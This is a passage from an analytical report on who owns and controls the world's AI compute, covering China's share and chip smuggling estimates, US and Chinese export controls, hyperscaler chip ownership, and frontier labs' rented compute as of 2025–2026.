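Much of the difference between 15% and 10% comes from the unit. At 16 bits, the American machines in the supercomputer dataset have about five times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100e, the usual unit, the dataset's totals are 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. China's share of these three is 11%, close to the later estimate, and would be smaller with other countries included. A likely reason the share is lower in H100e than at 16 bits is that fewer of the Chinese machines have a published 8-bit rating.

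The import-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* relies on customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but about 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average.

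The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. Chinese companies had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100e, or 5.5%. Adding the smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million, or 8.5%. Because the smuggling estimate is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 7% to 13%, a range that includes the import-based estimate of 10%.

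None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The figures also depend on limited information about China. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022, probably to avoid US sanctions, and Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese part of the supercomputer data as a lower bound. But the dataset's researchers found that their coverage of China, at 10% to 20% of an estimate by the research firm IDC, was similar to their coverage of the world. This makes it less likely that secrecy alone explains China's small share.

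### Smuggled chips and Huawei

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. These restrictions gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to get the chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two kinds of evidence to estimate how many did so.

The first estimate starts from indictments and news investigations about chips that left the legal supply chain. The known cases add up to about 280,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90%. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages in the indictment suggest a larger amount. In the other case, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company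 in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

Epoch AI then discounts these cases for false or exaggerated allegations and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. It assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate is based on the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists counted dozens of sellers and learned the size of some deals. Multiplying a plausible number of sellers by a plausible number of chips per seller, and allowing for buyers who arranged their own imports, gives about 700,000 H100e.

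A weighted combination gives the central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, more than half of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. The detection rate is the weakest input because it draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI modeled its gray-market estimate on the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods were independent.

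Trade records are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of these servers may already be counted in the known cases, so the 180,000 should not be added to the total.

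Smuggling matters more to China because its own chip production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site. Liang counts three Chinese sites among the world's 60 largest. Along with its smaller share of compute, China therefore has smaller individual data centers, which matters for training runs that need many chips in one place.

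### How states direct compute they do not own

A government can influence far more compute through law than it owns, most clearly through export controls. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with US limits on sales to China. Chinese buyers had imported about 220,000 H100e of these chips, about the planned size of Solstice, when the US government stopped further sales by requiring a license in April 2025.

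China's government has used similar power over its own companies. The US lifted its restrictions on H20 exports to China in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. One of its likely aims was to make Chinese companies buy more domestic hardware, even though they would get less compute in the short term.

The United States can also limit how much compute other countries get. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it, but foreign governments had seen that a US president was willing to ration chips. CNAS argues that the current shortage gives the US more leverage, since a country that loses access to American chips cannot easily replace them.

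The U.S. government's main domestic tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts that serve national defense and fill them before other orders. In a crisis, the government could try to use it to get cloud capacity or new chips before other customers. In 2023, the Biden administration issued an order under the act that made companies report computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, about 50,000 H100e at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

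Emergency powers may go further. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war, but whether this covers an AI data center is untested.

Members of Congress have also proposed giving the government more power over chips. The GAIN AI Act would make vendors offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which would make smuggling harder. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. That would close the main legal way for Chinese companies to use restricted chips.

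A government that can decide who receives AI chips has more influence over the distribution of compute than one that owns a few supercomputers. Even if every machine in the table of public systems were finished, including the five gigafactories, the total would be about 1.5 million H100e. The United States hosts roughly 72% of the world's AI compute, or about 32 million H100e if that share applies to the July 2026 stock. American law applies to nearly all of that compute and to the Nvidia chips in most other countries.

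This argument is strong for the power to deny compute and weaker for the power to use it. Blocking a sale to China does not give the US government any more chips to run its own models. A priority order could, but the government would have to pay for the capacity, find staff who can use it and accept that other customers would lose theirs. Companies could also challenge an order in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress must also periodically renew the Defense Production Act. The government can use a machine like El Capitan every day without any of these steps.

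Even the power to deny chips to other countries depends on foreign governments. Taiwan and Malaysia have to help stop smuggling because the servers pass through them. In June 2026 Taiwan raided technology firms over servers with Nvidia chips that had gone to China, Macau and Hong Kong, according to AFP's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). Officials were considering a broader ban that would let them prosecute such shipments as crimes, according to James's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (2026).

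The US government also has to consider how China might retaliate. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs and supplies more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China would probably suffer more from a break in trade, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But the potential harm to the United States is large enough to affect policy. In June 2026 the US government held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese entities, partly to contain tensions with China, according to *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026).

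Most countries have far less legal power over compute than the United States or China. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activities on a country's territory and those of companies headquartered there, and argue that neither alone gives a government control. By their count, Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies are linked to one. A country that hosts a foreign company's data center can tax it, inspect it or shut off its power, but usually cannot make the owner send the next generation of chips, without which the site would soon fall behind.

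## 2022 to 2026: five companies come to own most AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of global AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. It bases these figures on two datasets. AI Chip Sales contains estimates of how many chips each designer has sold, and AI Chip Owners divides those chips among the buyers.

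### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so its sales matter most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset starts from the data center computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, which totaled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That figure excludes gaming cards and networking equipment, and the researchers assume that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware.

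They then use what Nvidia's executives tell investors to split the revenue among chip models, and divide each model's revenue by its price. Nvidia rarely discloses its prices, so the researchers rely mostly on journalists and analysts. They assume $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell chips. At the GB200 price, that would be 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

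Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, compared with the model's estimate of 4.3 million. The model's count of Blackwell chips was too low, so the researchers may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to the older chips.

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the researchers estimate what it pays Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. They divide this by a price per chip, calculated from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 they mainly use a number Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei's chips they rely on analysts.

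Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its Nvidia figures as the most reliable and its Amazon figures as the least. In January 2026, Epoch AI was relatively confident that Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. Two months later, according to its *Changelog*, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because it had begun using Amazon's own disclosure, which removed about 700,000 H100e from the total. An earlier revision raised the estimated compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because the researchers decided Google had moved to newer models sooner than they had assumed.

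### Dividing the chips among buyers

Through 2025, Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainium chips. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify because many buy through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

Nvidia has told investors that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of its data center revenue for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset takes this group to be Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding Meta, which does not rent out chips, brings the share to about 60%.

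The researchers divide this total among the five companies starting from two sets of analyst estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. The research firm Omdia counted chips and also found that Microsoft bought the most in 2024, with 485,000 against Meta's 224,000. The researchers average the two, convert the result to a share of data center revenue, and adjust it for 2025.

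| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share, most of 2025 | Reason for the 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | Its capital spending fits a stable share |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | Its capital spending grew quickly |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | Nvidia's statements imply that cloud companies bought more |
| Google | 8% | 9% | Nvidia's statements imply that cloud companies bought more |
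| Oracle | about 5% | 7% to 8% | Its capital spending tripled |

Capital spending provides a check on these shares. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its capital spending in 2025, which is unlikely for a company expanding mainly because of AI. The check is less reliable for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses too.

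Hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less for chips than other buyers, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers have a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The researchers therefore raise the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%.

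CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses enough for a more direct estimate. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,470 watts per GPU including the rest of the server. In 2025 it reported only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Dividing the added power by the power each newer chip needs implies a fleet of about 781,000 H100e. Adding chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed gives 852,000, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion during 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

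The inputs are less certain for most other owners, so the researchers repeat the calculation many times, each time drawing total sales, prices and shares at random from their plausible ranges. They report the median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is clear which company owns more. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than expected, both Microsoft and Meta probably own more than expected, and Microsoft remains ahead.

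### What each company owns

Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) is in its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of about 20 million | How estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
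| Google | about 5 million | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | 2.8 to 3.3 million | 14% to 17% | Rough calculation |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | 2.1 to 2.5 million | 11% to 12% | Rough calculation |
| Oracle | 0.9 to 1.1 million | 5% to 6% | Rough calculation |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 550,000 | 3% | Epoch AI |

The ranges for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were calculated outside Epoch AI's simulation. The low ends are each company's share of Nvidia's revenue multiplied by the roughly 12.8 million H100e that Nvidia had sold outside China, plus Amazon's Trainium2 chips. They total 5.8 million. The high ends are scaled up to total about 6.9 million, the amount these three must own if the five hyperscalers own 71% of 20 million. AMD chips and Amazon's older chips, which the low ends leave out, probably explain part of the gap.

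Other summaries of the same data give the five companies a smaller share. In what was apparently an earlier version, Epoch AI put it at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. Both figures are lower than in the current version, so Epoch AI must have revised the data. It is unclear what changed, but it cannot have been the cut to Amazon's chips, which would have lowered the hyperscalers' share.

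"Over 60%" can also refer to the hyperscalers' share of the compute in Nvidia's chips, which is around 60%, or to the share of all AI compute that comes from chips Nvidia designed, which is over 60%. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute is consistent with their owning near 71% of all AI compute. Sixty percent of Nvidia's compute is about 8 million H100e, and adding the TPUs and Trainium2 chips brings the hyperscalers to nearly 13 million, or 64% of the world total. AMD chips and Amazon's older chips would bring their share closer to 71%.

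### The other 29%

Everyone outside the five companies owned about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips held by CoreWeave, SpaceX and China, including smuggled chips, leaves roughly 2.5 million without a clear owner. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. This group probably includes many sovereign AI projects.

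CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If it also has more AI computing power than those 15 companies combined, they have less than 852,000 H100e together. At least 1.6 million H100e would then belong to neoclouds elsewhere, very small neoclouds, or other kinds of buyers.

Some of those other buyers are ordinary companies. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, mainly for self-driving cars. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million each for racks of 72 Nvidia GB300s. Research institutions have much less. The MI300A, which AMD designed mainly for scientific machines such as those at US national laboratories, makes up a small part of AMD's sales.

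### How fast the stock is growing

The total of about 20 million H100e is for chips sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were operating then, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Earlier counts of chips sold were lower, at more than 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* and 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

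Growth was fastest in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, led by Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter and about 422,000 in the fourth. Epoch AI finds that quarterly compute sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not appeared in its reported sales by July 2026.

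In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100 equivalents and Google took delivery of 976,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. AMD, Amazon and Huawei together added about 580,000, for a total of 4.5 million.

The world total for 2026 is less certain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 would grow to 31 million by mid-2026. Starting instead from the 20 million at the end of 2025 and adding two more quarters of sales, growing at the usual rate from 4.5 million a quarter, gives 33 million.

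Both results are well below the 44 million that Liang's figures for large data centers imply for July 2026. If sales had followed their trend, the stock would have reached about 42 million only at the end of September. The 44 million figure is probably too high, unless sales accelerated sharply in early 2026. If the total were 31 million, the planned US government machine Solstice would be about 0.8% of the world's AI compute, instead of 0.5% to 0.6%. If the trend has continued, the stock will pass 50 million by the end of December.

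Google's chips are part of the reason for the growth. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. The compute shipped doubled from the previous quarter, while the number of chips rose only about 65%, because the newer TPUs are more powerful. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter, up 221% from a year earlier. That revenue includes chips for companies other than Google.

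Google does not own all of these TPUs. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive said TPU shipments for Anthropic were rising too. Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth, and Broadcom expected to supply one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Counting every TPU as Google's was reasonable through 2025 but would now overstate what Google owns.

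### What hyperscalers do with their chips

Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud division. This includes chips that outside customers rent and chips that run Google's Gemini models for businesses. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total, counting the cloud compute that runs Gemini.

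Meta has no cloud business and uses a large share of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are now large neural networks built much like language models, and they rank content for billions of people. Outside estimates suggest that Meta's compute in mid-2025 was split about equally between recommender systems and its most advanced AI work. If that split still held at the end of the year, Meta's recommender systems used more compute than CoreWeave owned. Meta has since shifted its priorities toward its AI lab, so the recommender share has probably fallen.

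Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon mainly rent out their chips. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own AI models, but their labs seem less advanced than Google's and Meta's and probably use less compute.

Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. Meta has signed deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. So some of the compute counted as neocloud-owned is available to a hyperscaler while the contract lasts.

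### Why ownership became so concentrated

The simplest reason five companies came to own most AI chips is that they had the money to buy them. Nvidia's GB200 racks cost about $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, so 100,000 GPUs cost $4.4 billion to $4.9 billion, not counting the building and power supply. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Their large profits from software and advertising let them buy chips before AI products had earned much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

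CoreWeave planned to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, about six to seven times its 2025 revenue, so it has to raise most of the money from lenders and investors. They are likely to want a higher return from a young company with one main business than from Microsoft.

This advantage may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would need to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep spending at that rate, though they could probably still borrow on better terms than a neocloud.

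Their discounts on Nvidia chips matter much less. Even with a 10% discount, a hyperscaler gets only about 6% more chips than the average price would imply, which cannot explain a 71% share.

Designing their own chips helps these companies more, especially Google. Epoch AI estimated that Google paid Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has 0.93 H100e, or about $4,400 per H100e. An H100 cost about $25,000, and the newer GB200 costs roughly $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. Google's figure leaves out the cost of designing the TPU and writing its software, so the comparison overstates its advantage. But a company that buys millions of chips can spread those costs across all of them, which a small cloud company cannot do. SemiAnalysis argues that the cost advantage of TPUs is large enough to benefit buyers before they use one, presumably because Nvidia has to offer them better terms.

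Large buyers also reserved scarce chips early. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion, before Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers. By January 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks. Broadcom has since agreed to supply parts for Google's AI racks through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. These commitments give suppliers a reason to expand but leave less for later buyers.

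Even Google could not get all the chips it wanted. One industry analyst said Google buys large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it does not have enough TPUs to fill its data centers. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, and only three companies make most of it.

An early order could help a small company too. In the summer of 2022 CoreWeave ordered $100 million worth of H100s, and it was renting them out by early 2023. It had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, many of them low-powered, and 250,000 two years later.

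Sites with enough electricity were also scarce. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Oracle leased over two gigawatts of US data center capacity, more than any other company. It does not pay for these leases until the developer hands over a finished building, so it could secure sites first and spend its own money mainly on chips. Power contracts have less public evidence than chip orders, so it is hard to say how much of the concentration power contracts explain.

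Nvidia is working against this trend by investing in neoclouds and supporting them in other ways, so that a few hyperscalers do not dominate its market. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, when the hyperscalers' share of its data center revenue fell to slightly over 50%. With Anthropic also buying its own TPUs, the five companies' share of AI chips may have peaked, but Epoch AI's latest figure is for the end of 2025.

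### How wrong the estimate could be

Much of the ownership estimate depends on shares that analysts worked out before most of the chips existed. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at year-end. The Bloomberg and Omdia figures date from January 2025 or earlier. Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales was also well below Epoch AI's, perhaps because it covered only part of the year. The researchers also had to use public figures, while analysts reserve their more detailed work for paying clients.

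If the analysts attributed too many chips to Microsoft, most of the excess probably belongs to another hyperscaler, because Nvidia has disclosed the hyperscalers' combined share. Such errors affect the companies' ranking more than that combined share.

The combined share would change more if the researchers had misread which companies Nvidia's statements cover. If the five hyperscalers owned 50% of Nvidia's chips instead of 60%, about 1.3 million H100e would belong to other owners, and the hyperscalers' share of the world total would fall from 71% to about 64%. They would still own most of the world's AI compute, but their share would have risen much less since early 2024, or possibly not at all.

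The comparison between companies is uneven because the researchers count most owners' chips from the date of sale, but mostly count SpaceX's once a data center is running. SpaceX's share is therefore probably too low. The dataset also leaves out chips Nvidia has not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because the two companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, called MTIA. Including both companies' chips would raise the hyperscalers' share.

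The dataset also still counts chips that owners have retired, but this matters little because the stock has grown so fast. The A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 280,000 H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the world total would be only 1.4% lower.

Joint ownership is harder to correct for. Outside investors own part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and will own part of Hyperion, a large data center that Meta is building. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the buildings, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Assigning each site's chips to the company in control doesn't show who would lose money if demand for AI fell.

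These arrangements are getting larger. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, which closed in June 2026, is for Anthropic's one gigawatt of TPUs. Depending on the contracts, those chips could belong to Anthropic, to the investors or to a company set up to hold them.

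## 2023 to 2026: frontier labs rent a growing share

In the $35 billion financing deal for Anthropic, a company set up for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Neither Google nor Anthropic owns the chips. OpenAI also owns virtually none of the chips it uses.

### Why labs rent

Labs plan to use far more compute than they can pay for in advance. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how outside investors came to supply most of the money. Anthropic promises years of lease payments, and investors lend against that promise, with the server racks as collateral.

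Suppliers also take on some of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover losses on $30 billion of AI XPV's debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

The buildings have their own chain of owners and lenders. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the plan, the developer TeraWulf builds the data center, a cloud company called Fluidstack rents it, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google partly guarantees Fluidstack's rent. The five sites have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity and about $15.2 billion of debt.

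### Who rents from whom

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) mostly use chips that their parent companies own.

Some companies both rent out chips and rent them from others. Google rents chips to Anthropic and Meta, and was due to begin renting from SpaceX in October 2026. The table lists some of the largest contracts. The terms for Amazon come from the investment firm InterCapital, and most of the others come from Epoch AI.

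| Tenant | Landlord | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month from October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | $150 million a month |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22 billion of contracts signed in 2025 |
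| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years |

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to H100e, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI had and how much power each one uses.

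An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server, networking and other computing equipment. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's peak rate. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s with the combined peak rate of about 1,210 H100s.

OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. Because it mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year match what Nvidia had sold shortly before. On this assumption, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024. It added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, when Nvidia was selling many Blackwell chips, and reached about 1.74 million H100e. Each megawatt added in 2025 supplied about 1,040 H100e, which is between the per-megawatt figures for the H100 and the GB200. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, while its compute roughly quadrupled.

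The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling and other overhead, which would leave less power for the chips. Epoch AI gives this only a 10% chance, partly because it would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e.

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing implies a total of 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, similar to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, it implies 506,000, about 30% more than the estimate from power. The growth of OpenAI's compute in 2025 is therefore less certain than its total at the end of that year.

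### Five labs, about 6 million H100e

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five labs that Epoch AI believes had the most compute in 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference. The 2024 figures for the other four labs come from the dataset's documentation.

| Lab | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
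| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |
| Total | about 1.5 million | about 6.1 million | roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million |

The range for the total is a rough calculation that treats the errors in the five estimates as independent. The documentation also has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

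The five labs' 6.1 million H100e were about 31% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, and about 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. The second comparison is fairer because the lab estimates leave out chips awaiting installation.

If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e would have been operating. Fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running too, which would lower the labs' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Under either assumption, the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

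The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while the five labs' compute grew about fourfold. Measured against chips sold, the labs' share rose from about 22% to 31%.

Compute also goes to smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems at Google and Meta, and models for video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't know how much Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models, and the dataset does not yet cover Chinese labs.

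The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, Epoch AI allows for a larger error and compares the result with Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for Anthropic. Rainier's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and an Amazon site in Mississippi that probably serves Anthropic had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

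Anthropic's reported spending on compute in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which seems low for a lab with about 70% as much compute. Cheaper chips could explain some of the difference, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

### Why the ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide

The main difficulty in estimating compute for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is working out how their parent companies divide their chips. About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running, split about evenly between its cloud business and all other uses. DeepMind uses part of each half, so Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of each separately.

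| Part of Google's running compute | Size | DeepMind's share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud business | 50% | 35% | 20% to 61% |
| Everything else | 50% | 57% | 40% to 81% |

Averaging the two gives DeepMind 46% of 3.4 million, or about 1.6 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two shares, which are partly guesses. Epoch AI keeps the cloud share low because Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic was using less than 1 million H100e for inference.

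DeepMind's share of the other half is harder to judge. Google's parent company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also pays less for each unit of compute, so DeepMind may have had as much research compute as OpenAI. But DeepMind shares this half with Google's other products.

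Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of that (range 33% to 81%) to Meta's AI lab. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have been renting by the end of 2025. In early 2025 Meta expected most of its capital spending to go to its core business, which includes recommender systems. It then spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised them more compute per researcher than any rival. It is unclear how many chips Meta had moved from its core business to the lab by the end of the year.

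### Research, training and serving users

In 2025, OpenAI used roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training and a similar amount to serve around one billion users. Research and training had taken a larger share of its compute in 2024.

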